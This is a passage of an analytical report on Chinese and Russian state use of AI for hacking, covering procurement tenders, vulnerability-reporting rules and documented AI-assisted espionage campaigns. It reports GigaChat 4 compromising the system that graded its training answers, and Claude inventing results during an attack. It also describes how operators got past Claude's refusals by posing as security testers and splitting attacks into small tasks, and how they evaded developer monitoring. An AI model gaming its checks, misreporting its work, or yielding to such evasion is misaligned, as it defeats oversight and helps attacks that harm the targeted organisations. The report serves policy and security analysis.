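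These limits protect the regime from embarrassment but do not address hacking. A model that refuses to discuss Putin's critics can still write attack code for anyone who asks. People who download GigaChat can also retrain it to remove the limits.

Russian developers have published much less about dangerous capabilities. Sberbank reports no tests of whether its models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, either in its press release for GigaChat 4 or in its documentation for the two earlier models. It may run such tests privately, and the strongest American and Chinese developers have only recently begun to publish theirs in any detail. Still, Sberbank released the weights of a model that it advertises as able to work for hours unsupervised, and included no such test results in the announcement.

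According to Sberbank's press release, GigaChat 4 compromised the system that was supposed to check its answers to math problems during training, so that the system began solving the problems for it. Sberbank lists this among the things GigaChat 4 can do, next to winning a survival game. The behavior resembles the summer's incidents, in which agents got around a task in a way their operators had not intended. It probably did no harm in this case, but a developer that advertises such behavior as an achievement may not look very hard for more serious examples.

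Rules on agents are also light. At AI Journey, digital development minister Maksut Shadayev signed a manifesto on using agents to write software. Under the manifesto, ITWeb reports, a person should set an agent's goal, grant its permissions, accept its results and be able to stop it. These conditions are close to what human authorization would require in a hacking operation, but the manifesto is voluntary and applies to software development, so it doesn't bind the security services. Digital Watch's *Kremlin launches new push for domestic AI development* reports that Putin has warned against regulating AI too strictly.

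### Using Chinese models instead

A Russian hacking unit could use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of waiting for GigaChat to improve. Kimi's self-reported score on ExploitBench is higher than Mythos Preview's. Even if that score is too high, Russians could download the model on the same day as users in China.

Running the model would require little hardware. Like Kimi K3, it would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Three standard eight-chip servers would hold it and leave some room for working memory. Those 24 chips are less than 0.3 percent of the number that Sberbank reportedly acquired. A country that uses open-weight models this way trails the frontier by as long as China does, plus the time it takes to set the model up.

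Vedyakhin says that putting confidential information into a foreign model is prohibited, and Putin wants only Russian-made AI used for national security. The reason they give is that data might flow abroad, but a downloaded model running on a Russian server sends nothing to its developer. Russian officials could still worry that a Chinese developer had trained hidden behavior into the model. That is a stronger reason to keep it out of a ministry's archives than to avoid using it to attack someone else's network.

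In practice, Russians already use foreign AI technology. According to Glavcom, The New York Times found that many Russian companies still use American and Chinese models. The first officially registered AI assistant for Russian civil servants runs on open-source software by American developers, including Ollama, a program for running language models. The group that Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence used Claude.

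GigaChat would still be useful to the Russian state in two ways. The first is as a fallback if Chinese developers or Beijing withhold the strongest models. Russia could keep using the weights it had already downloaded, but it would get no newer ones.

The second is the experience of the people who build it. Vedyakhin says foreign governments can download GigaChat for free but lack the specialists to adapt it to their needs. Russia has such specialists at Sberbank, although fewer than before the war. A team that can train a 708-billion-parameter model can probably remove the refusals from a Chinese model and train it further on hacking material.

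## How the Chinese and Russian militaries and security services use AI models

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes thousands of requests for AI products, so outsiders know much more about what it wants than about what it uses. Russia reveals far less about its military purchases. The best evidence about Russia comes from drones Ukraine has recovered and mostly concerns small image-recognition programs, not frontier models.

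### What Chinese units want to buy

PLA units often buy products by publishing tenders, notices that describe what they need and invite companies to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), written for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examines more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. The units wanted AI to find submarines, track ships and satellites, make and detect deepfakes, and translate Ukrainian. One unit asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once.

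Most of the cyber tenders the study describes are for defense, such as detecting intruders or luring them onto decoy systems. A few could help an attacker. One was for a platform that simulates ways of tricking people into revealing secrets. Another was for a tool to test encryption methods, apparently including one the Japanese government used until 2013. Such a tool might help the PLA read old intercepted messages.

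The 9,000 tenders include requests for robots, virtual-reality equipment and data storage, so the total is not a count of requests for language models. The period they cover also ended before DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025. Later studies searched for particular models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that named DeepSeek. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and tenders and found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Reuters could not verify all of Jamestown's documents.

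The newest work describes individual tenders in more detail. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) draws on three years of PLA documents. In November, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese models. The Indian news agency IANS summarized the report's military findings in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

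| Date of tender | Models named | What the unit wanted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model to run and adapt on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling | McFaul and Bresnick |
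| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, analysis of flight paths and comparison of images | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Models for writing software and building agents, with no internet access | IANS |

Other tenders called for using DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, support "psychological attack" systems and write medical records. Much of this is office work for which companies also use language models.

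Several of the models are also small. DeepSeek-70B is probably a version of Meta's open-weight Llama that DeepSeek retrained on the outputs of its own larger model. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes how PLA researchers adapted Llama even earlier. The PLA evidently experiments with weaker models rather than waiting for the best one.

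### What a tender can prove

A tender shows what a unit wanted and was willing to request publicly, but not whether anyone delivered a working product or soldiers used it. Probasco and colleagues state this limit explicitly, and they think many of the tenders are for trials because the budgets are small and the deadlines are often only three to six months away.

A contract award is slightly better evidence, since it shows that a supplier took the job. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 awards from the same two years. Companies outside the traditional defense industry won 764 of them, more than either of the other two groups. This supports the idea that progress at commercial developers reaches the military quickly. However, an award doesn't show that the product worked.

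The public record is also a biased sample. The PLA has little reason to advertise its most sensitive hacking tools, so the tenders probably understate its interest in offensive cyber operations. They may overstate how much AI it uses for everything else, because failed trials leave the same public records as successful ones.

Patents and research papers are even weaker evidence, since an inventor can patent something that nobody builds. In June 2025, Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concluded from papers, patents, procurement records and contractors' claims that the PLA was very likely already using generative AI in intelligence work. One patent application from December 2024 proposed a model specifically for military intelligence. The company, which sells threat intelligence, cautions that its sources don't necessarily represent official policy.

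Researchers' claims about their own systems' performance need particular care. Reuters reported that a team at Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Speed is easier for a computer to achieve than accuracy, and the figure doesn't show whether any of the assessments were right.

### Military hackers and commercial developers

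In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province published the tender most relevant to hacking, which is for a cyber range. An AI attacker on such a range could give defenders practice or help a unit develop methods for real attacks. The system's official name refers to building the skills of cybersecurity staff, which suggests training, but the same staff might later carry out attacks.

The House committees cite a cyber range tender dated July 10 that uses the same two phrases about attack and penetration. The tender may belong to the same project, so the two reports may describe the same range. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

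Apart from the tenders, the committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which they understand to handle cyber espionage and electronic warfare, visited Z.ai's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

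The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that an American developer judged Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. If so, the bureau would be interested in the model, but it could download it without visiting the company. A relationship with Z.ai would be more useful for getting unreleased models, versions without refusals, or help with retraining. Nothing published shows that the bureau got any of these. The committees' Republican chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, and part of their evidence is classified, so outsiders can't check how strong it is.

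Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for Reuters. In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 judged outside models unsuitable for classified data. The unit has links to military intelligence and cyber operations, according to Головне в Україні's *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the review. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write short descriptions of computer code, then used the descriptions to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks.

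This is small-scale distillation from a teacher model that was already old. A tool that explains code could help analysts look for flaws, but the review doesn't say that the unit used it for hacking. Other papers describe shrinking an image model to fit on a drone, so that the drone could navigate and help select targets after losing its radio link. Anthropic warned that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards, which is a disadvantage for most users but not much of one for a military intelligence unit.

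### From a software flaw to the Ministry of State Security

Chinese services can also benefit from flaws that companies find with AI. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that provides software or network equipment in China must report flaws in its products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. A flaw that a model found could travel as follows:

1. A software company uses a model to search its own product, and its engineers confirm that a flaw is real.
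2. Within 48 hours, the company tells the industry ministry which product and versions are affected, how the flaw works and how much damage it could do.
3. The ministry's platform passes the report to the police ministry's cybersecurity center and to CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency center.
4. CNCERT/CC shares it with technical partners, some of which have ties to the security services.
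5. Government hackers can then write an attack while the company is still working on a patch.

The evidence for the fourth step comes mainly from *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The study found that the partners with access to the reports included the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, as well as a university and a security company that had worked with PLA hackers.

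The fifth step is an inference, because neither Microsoft nor Cary and Del Rosso traced a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack. Microsoft observed in its *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the reporting rules were a likely reason. That is plausible, but the hackers could also have found more flaws themselves.

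In November 2018, a researcher at the security company 360 won a Chinese hacking contest with an attack on the iPhone. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Chinese intelligence used the attack against Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw about two months after the contest. Flaws were therefore passing from Chinese researchers to intelligence services before the rules existed, so the rules formalized this practice more than they created it. 360 now claims to have a Chinese equivalent of Mythos.

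The 48-hour duty applies only to the product's provider, including foreign companies in China, which is narrower than many descriptions suggest. If 360's tool found a flaw in Windows, the rules would encourage but not require 360 to tell the authorities. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. One of the official platforms for voluntary reports belongs to a testing center that Western researchers identify as a bureau of the Ministry of State Security.

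Chinese companies are under pressure to report more than the written rules require. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in an open-source program that companies worldwide used, and reported it to the program's American maintainers. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

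AI would mainly increase the number of reports. If Chinese companies found as many serious flaws in their own products as the early Glasswing partners did, the ministry would receive more than 10,000 reports. At the historical rate of 5 to 6 percent, attackers would exploit 500 to 600 of these flaws, and a model that writes attacks quickly could raise that share. If a company took 90 days to release a patch, a common deadline, hackers who got the report on the third day would have almost three months to exploit the flaw.

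The services don't need a good model of their own for this path, but a service that has one can search for flaws itself without telling any company about them.

### What is known about Chinese limits

Some PLA units isolate their models. The May 2026 tender required four families of models to work entirely on an internal network without internet access, and Unit 96941 had similar concerns about outside models. The purpose appears to be secrecy rather than containment, but isolation also prevents an agent from attacking a stranger's software project over the internet. The tenders that researchers have described don't cover real operations, where this isolation has to end.

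It is also unclear whether Chinese units remove refusals from their models. The House Homeland Security Committee says doing so would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing power.

China officially supports human control of military AI, a position it took in a 2021 paper for United Nations talks. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment covers who must approve the steps of a hacking operation.

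According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees AI that supports decisions as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also notes that the leadership distrusts its own chain of command. Human authorization is a meaningful limit only if officers are willing to overrule the AI, and they may be unwilling if their superiors trust the software more than they trust them. Distrustful superiors might also insist on approving operations themselves, which would slow AI-supported operations.

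Chinese military researchers worry about the reliability of AI. *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* (Colville) describes a 2025 article by researchers from the Joint Staff of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. They warn of a "trust crisis" because nobody can see how a model reaches its decisions. They expect AI to make cybersecurity more uncertain, since both sides will use it to look for weaknesses, and they ask whether the operator, the developer or the state should be held responsible for civilian deaths or war crimes.

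Colville points out that the article may be signaling or even misdirection, but other sources describe similar doubts. Cheung and Lau found that some powerful PLA institutions support using DeepSeek while others remain skeptical. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found defense experts who doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war.

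These writings are evidence that Chinese officers worry about losing control of AI. But they are not rules, and they mostly concern the battlefield, where a mistake can kill the PLA's own soldiers. A hacking unit whose AI agent strays into a foreign company's network faces a much smaller risk. No public document describes how the Cyberspace Force or the Ministry of State Security tests its AI agents or who must approve a target, though this is only weak evidence that they have no such rules.

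### AI in Russian drones and command software

Russia has taken much of its military purchasing out of public view, so there is no Russian counterpart to the CSET studies. Equipment from the battlefield provides some of the missing evidence. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can find and select targets by itself. It carried a small Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a processor for robots and cameras.

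Russia wants this technology mainly because Ukraine jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot. An image-recognition program on the drone compares each camera frame with the last and steers toward the target, so the attack can continue after the signal is lost. The V2U drone may also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, which would help it when satellite signals are jammed.

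A program like this can recognize vehicles, but unlike a frontier model, it can't read code or plan a break-in. The largest version of the Jetson Orin has 64 gigabytes of memory, while a model like Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes. Russia's progress with drones is therefore weak evidence about whether it could build or run a Mythos-level model.

The V2U drone shows that Russia will let a machine choose a target without a person's approval, at least when jamming leaves no alternative. Hackers can usually stay connected to their AI agent and stop it, so a military that accepts autonomy in a drone might still require approval in a cyber operation.

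Russia also uses software to coordinate its forces. Glaz/Groza, for example, converts drone observations into coordinates for artillery, a task that doesn't require a language model. The defense ministry is introducing a more ambitious system, Svod, which is supposed to combine satellite images, drone video and other reports into one picture for commanders, with AI helping to analyze them. A language model could help summarize the written reports, but public descriptions don't make clear whether Svod contains one.

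Moscow's police also use image recognition, in the form of facial recognition on the metro. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that they had violated the rights of a protester whom they had apparently traced this way.

### Language models in Russian intelligence work

The best documented use of generative AI by a Russian service is propaganda. In December 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organization that it said worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the Treasury, the center used generative AI to write false stories for a network of at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets. It ran the AI tools on its own server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked them. The GRU helped pay for the server and the rent on the apartment that housed it.

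This is a small but clear example of a state service paying to avoid the limits that private companies impose. However, the case involved disinformation rather than hacking, and the Treasury did not name the models. Writing fake news articles doesn't require a model near the frontier.

Russian intelligence has also used a frontier model when it could get access to one, if Anthropic is right that the hackers who used Claude in 2026 belonged to Midnight Blizzard. There is no comparable public evidence that the GRU or another service has used GigaChat for intelligence work. Some agencies may well use it, given Putin's preference for Russian-made AI, but the two documented cases suggest that Russian services will use whatever tool works.

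Russia's published limits are as vague as China's. Its diplomats have said at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that humans should remain responsible for such weapons, but they have opposed a binding treaty. The positions they took there don't cover hacking. Researchers have studied Russian military writing on the reliability of language models much less than the Chinese equivalent, so it is hard to tell whether Russian officers share the PLA's doubts.

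## Hacking campaigns by states that used AI

Tenders show what military units want to buy, but hacking campaigns are better evidence of how state-linked groups use AI, because investigators can sometimes recover the malware or even the hackers' instructions to the model. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security software, and the link to a government is usually their own judgment.

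### GTG-1002 and Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code to try to break into companies and government agencies. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a few of them.

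People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each network, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested attack code. A person had to approve the step from reconnaissance to attack. Claude then collected passwords, worked out which systems they opened and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People authorized the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

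Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got around that training by claiming to work for security companies testing their clients' defenses, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Such errors give even a ruthless attacker a practical reason to keep people involved.

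Security researchers criticized Anthropic's report mainly for what it left out. It contained no indicators of compromise (IOCs), the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attackers, as University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains. One consultant quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic had not given "a single IOC or attribution hint." The British researcher Kevin Beaumont told CyberScoop that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Others questioned how autonomous the attack was, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

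The missing evidence matters most for the attribution. Anthropic said it had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it gave outsiders no way to check. It can better judge what Claude did, because it has records of the requests. However, it can't see work that the operators did without Claude, so its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work may be too high. Beaumont is right about the techniques, and Anthropic itself says that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but the attack was new in how little human labor it took.

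### LAMEHUG and Midnight Blizzard

Two months before Anthropic detected GTG-1002, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found a much simpler use of AI. It was investigating reports from July 10, 2025, of emails that impersonated ministry officials and targeted government bodies. The attachments contained malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG and linked with medium confidence to APT28 (The Hacker News, 2025). Western governments attribute that group to the GRU.

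The LAMEHUG malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's online service. It sent task descriptions to the model, which turned them into one-line Windows commands for gathering information about the computer and copying documents from certain folders. The malware then ran the commands and sent the results to the hackers, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of hacking methods. People had written both the malware and the task descriptions, so the model did not decide whom to attack or what to steal.

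Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that IBM researchers thought this design could help hackers change tactics without writing new malware, and could make the malware harder to detect. OffSeq's *Analyzing LAMEHUG* describes LameHug as an apparent proof of concept. That seems right, because any programmer could have written those few commands into the malware directly. It is unclear how much the hackers stole with it.

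Refusals were hardly an obstacle in this case because ordinary users also ask for commands that list files. The hackers depended on Hugging Face, an American company at the time, which could have cut them off. They could have avoided this risk by running Qwen on their own hardware. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. They may have used Hugging Face for convenience, or because connections to a popular website attract little attention.

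Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-20006. The paper says Anthropic's attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. The company identified more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

The group used Claude at every stage. Agents set up phishing websites, sent the emails, ran commands on victims' systems and organized hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Other agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

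The hackers stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, mail records from at least eight organizations, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. They targeted traveling officials and drone makers by breaking into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirecting guests to servers that delivered malware.

This case is better documented than GTG-1002. Anthropic published indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026. Claude probably let the group attack more organizations with fewer people, but nobody outside the group knows what it would have stolen without Claude. The US government blames the same Russian intelligence service for the 2020 SolarWinds campaign, which got into several US government departments without any help from a language model.

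### Vapor Panda and DeepSeek

In the best-known DeepSeek case, the security company CrowdStrike reported on October 29, 2026, that hackers it connects to China had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike calls the group Vapor Panda, has tracked it since 2021 and describes it as "China-nexus." This term is looser than "state-sponsored" and doesn't identify an agency, although CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers also called the group a nation-state actor. Some accounts of the case, such as the one by Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson, leave out who was responsible.

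The hackers used ARTEX, an open-source harness for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) explains that one agent assigns tasks to others, which plan and carry out the break-in, and that all the agents share a record of their findings. Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

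The operator chose targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. Against a Greek government body, the operator supplied a 2022 file containing login keys that the victim had probably never replaced. The agent used them to read officials' email, found remote access settings in one user's sent messages, and got into the internal network. The operator also told agents to look for computers without CrowdStrike's security software.

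People did not review every action. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Meyers said that a hacker working by hand enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. At 1,500 an hour, a supervisor would have 2.4 seconds to read and approve each command.

Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organizations in 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and 19 American organizations in fields such as semiconductors, defense and nuclear energy. CrowdStrike's report confirms that the hackers were active inside nine networks. The company told CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, but that figure includes cases in which it has only moderate confidence.

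Michalis Bletsas, the head of Greece's national cybersecurity authority, confirmed that a known Chinese hacking group had attacked the foreign ministry, according to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*. He did not name the group, but other sources told Proto Thema that it was Vapor Panda. Bletsas's agency said it had dealt with the attack effectively and protected critical systems. Proto Thema reported that the hackers had read correspondence and entered the internal network.

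### Storm-0940 and other users of ARTEX

A week before CrowdStrike's report, Microsoft attributed another ARTEX campaign to Storm-0940, which it calls aligned with the Chinese state. Since September 2026, the group had targeted hundreds of organizations and compromised ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' IT. It then used stolen ConnectWise credentials to try to sign in to the Microsoft cloud accounts of more than 2,250 of the company's customers. The group often got privileged access to a victim's cloud systems in less than three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026).

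ConnectWise's chief executive agreed with the attribution. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected it and accused others of using cybersecurity as an excuse to smear China, according to *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026). Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in did not necessarily mean the hackers had taken data.

AI may have contributed less to this campaign than the headlines suggested. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that more than 151,000 automated password guesses all failed. Stolen ConnectWise credentials worked much better. The security firm Huntress saw more than 300 successful sign-ins, though it is uncertain how the group got the credentials. The hackers went through customers in sorted order, which Huntress thought indicated "a script working from a target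 list." Such a script doesn't need a language model. It is unclear which model the group used, because ARTEX works with almost any.

The use of ARTEX is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. CrowdStrike thinks a person in China, rather than a confirmed state-linked group, used it against South Korean financial institutions, allegedly with Claude Code. Google has seen extortion gangs use it since late August. Rohit Nambiar, a threat researcher at Google, called the activity a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers and said there was no evidence of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. But Meyers considers Vapor Panda sophisticated. Both can be right, since ARTEX lets beginners do more and experts attack more targets at once.

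ARTEX is a Chinese tool, apparently of private origin. The security company ThreatBook said one of its product managers started it as a personal project, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. The developer condemned its misuse and withdrew the code in October, but copies still circulate.

Language does not prove state involvement either. In November, the security company Kaspersky described an AI-assisted campaign by Chinese-speaking hackers against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, but did not link it to any known group. Anthropic's September report describes another Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that included two undergraduates in Hunan province. The group's AI agents tested attack code around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in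 a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a state sponsor. It also says the group's hands-on break-ins were all at Chinese organizations, which would be unusual targets for a unit of China's Ministry of State Security.

One of the students was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Discoveries by people like them could still reach the state through employers and contests, as the 2018 iPhone attack did.

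### Which models the groups chose

| Case | Linked to | Model | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Russia | Qwen2.5-Coder | Foreign, open-weight, on Hugging Face's servers |
| GTG-1002 | China | Claude | Foreign, closed |
| GTG-20006 | Russia | Claude | Foreign, closed |
| Vapor Panda | China | DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model | Domestic, open-weight; the other unknown |
| Storm-0940 | China | Unknown | Unknown |

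None of these groups is known to have used a model that its government built for hacking. Both Russian groups chose foreign models. The Chinese groups used an American model in 2025 and mainly a Chinese one in 2026, but two cases are too few to show a trend.

The groups that used Claude could have avoided Anthropic's safeguards by downloading an open-weight model instead. They presumably thought Claude was good enough to justify the trouble. State-linked groups will therefore put up with safeguards if the model is sufficiently better than one without them. As open-weight models improve, fewer groups will have a reason to do so.

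The refusals did impose some limits. Anthropic's September report also describes a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that it attributes to the Russian state. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused this request, the most dangerous one, but the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources and the rest of the operation continued.

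Monitoring did more than refusals to stop the two Claude campaigns. GTG-1002 persuaded Claude to help, but Anthropic eventually detected the group from the volume of its activity and banned its accounts. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers thinks Vapor Panda may have run its models on its own servers, where no developer could monitor it, which would also have cut its costs. A single break-in used about 1.4 billion input tokens, so the savings could have been large.

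Restricting access to the strongest models also seems to have worked so far. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers it caught used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

These cases are not a representative sample, though. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, and skilled groups may choose open-weight models to avoid its attention, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out. Investigators learn about a privately run model mainly when hackers leave traces, as Vapor Panda did. Open-weight models are therefore probably more common in state hacking than in the table, and a careful intelligence service with its own model might not appear there.

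The campaigns are also weak evidence of what a Mythos-level model would add. According to Anthropic, none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. Vapor Panda got into the Greek network with four-year-old keys. AI helped these groups mostly by doing ordinary work quickly and on many targets at once. But according to Cybersecurity Dive, a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek for an autonomous campaign, and also tried Claude Code, eventually went back to working by hand and succeeded that way.

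In the three campaigns where agents did most of the work and the division of labor is known, people still chose the targets. This fits the expectation that states will remove their models' refusals sooner than they will stop requiring human authorization. But approving targets limits agents much less than approving each step, which Vapor Panda's speed made impossible.

### EternalBlue and NotPetya

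Two attacks from 2017 show what can happen when a state's tool gets away from it. Neither involved AI.

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. The US National Security Agency developed it and reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone might have stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members have not been publicly identified, published EternalBlue.

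Many organizations had not installed the patch. In May, malware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

The hackers behind NotPetya used EternalBlue a month later. They took over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file taxes, and sent NotPetya to its customers. The malware then copied itself from computer to computer. It also stole passwords from infected machines, so it could spread even to computers with Microsoft's patch. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files.

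NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine through international companies whose Ukrainian offices ran M.E.Doc and shared networks with headquarters. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. A former White House official estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and other attacks.

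It is unclear whether the GRU expected the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. Some researchers think the agency meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. Nothing in the code kept the malware inside the country, and it even hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

A state can limit the harm its malware does outside the target. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, also spread far beyond its target, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and infected about 100,000 computers. But it did little harm to most of them, because its developers had programmed it to damage only equipment with a particular configuration. They had also programmed it to stop spreading after a set date.

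Russia has also been more careful since. Microsoft's 2022 report *Defending Ukraine* found that the Russian military was confining its destructive malware to particular Ukrainian networks. The GRU may have learned from the damage to Rosneft, as the regime-security argument would predict, or Moscow may have feared a NATO response during the invasion. But on the day of the invasion, a Russian attack on the satellite company Viasat cut off internet users across Europe and disabled remote monitoring of 5,800 German wind turbines. Russia's record gives reason to worry about harm to foreigners, but it doesn't show that the GRU is always indifferent to containment.

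Neither 2017 case is evidence of how China behaves. The closest Chinese example is from early 2021, when hackers whom the US government linked to the Ministry of State Security broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world. They left backdoors on many of the servers, and criminals could also use some of those backdoors. This was careless toward the victims, but the hackers didn't release self-spreading malware.

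EternalBlue illustrates the risk of theft more than the risk of careless use. The NSA had strong reasons to guard the exploit but still lost control of it, and other states did most of the known damage with it. A secretive Chinese or Russian intelligence service could lose control of a model's weights in the same way.

An attacker who uses an AI model is less likely to let the victim obtain a copy of it than one who uses an exploit. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs, possibly after capturing them during an American attack. A model can stay on the attacker's server and send only commands to the victim's computer, as in the campaign Kaspersky described. But a stolen model would be harder to neutralize than EternalBlue, because Microsoft could fix the one flaw that EternalBlue exploited,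 while a thief with a capable model could keep looking for new ones.

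## What Chinese authorities and developers restrict

Until the summer of 2026, Chinese AI rules dealt mainly with political content, and developers published the weights of very capable models with little sign of a safety review. Since August, regulators and most of the leading developers have become stricter about models' hacking ability. But almost all of the new limits apply to what foreigners and the Chinese public can access, so they are better evidence of caution in releasing models than of how the state uses them.

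### Rules for political content

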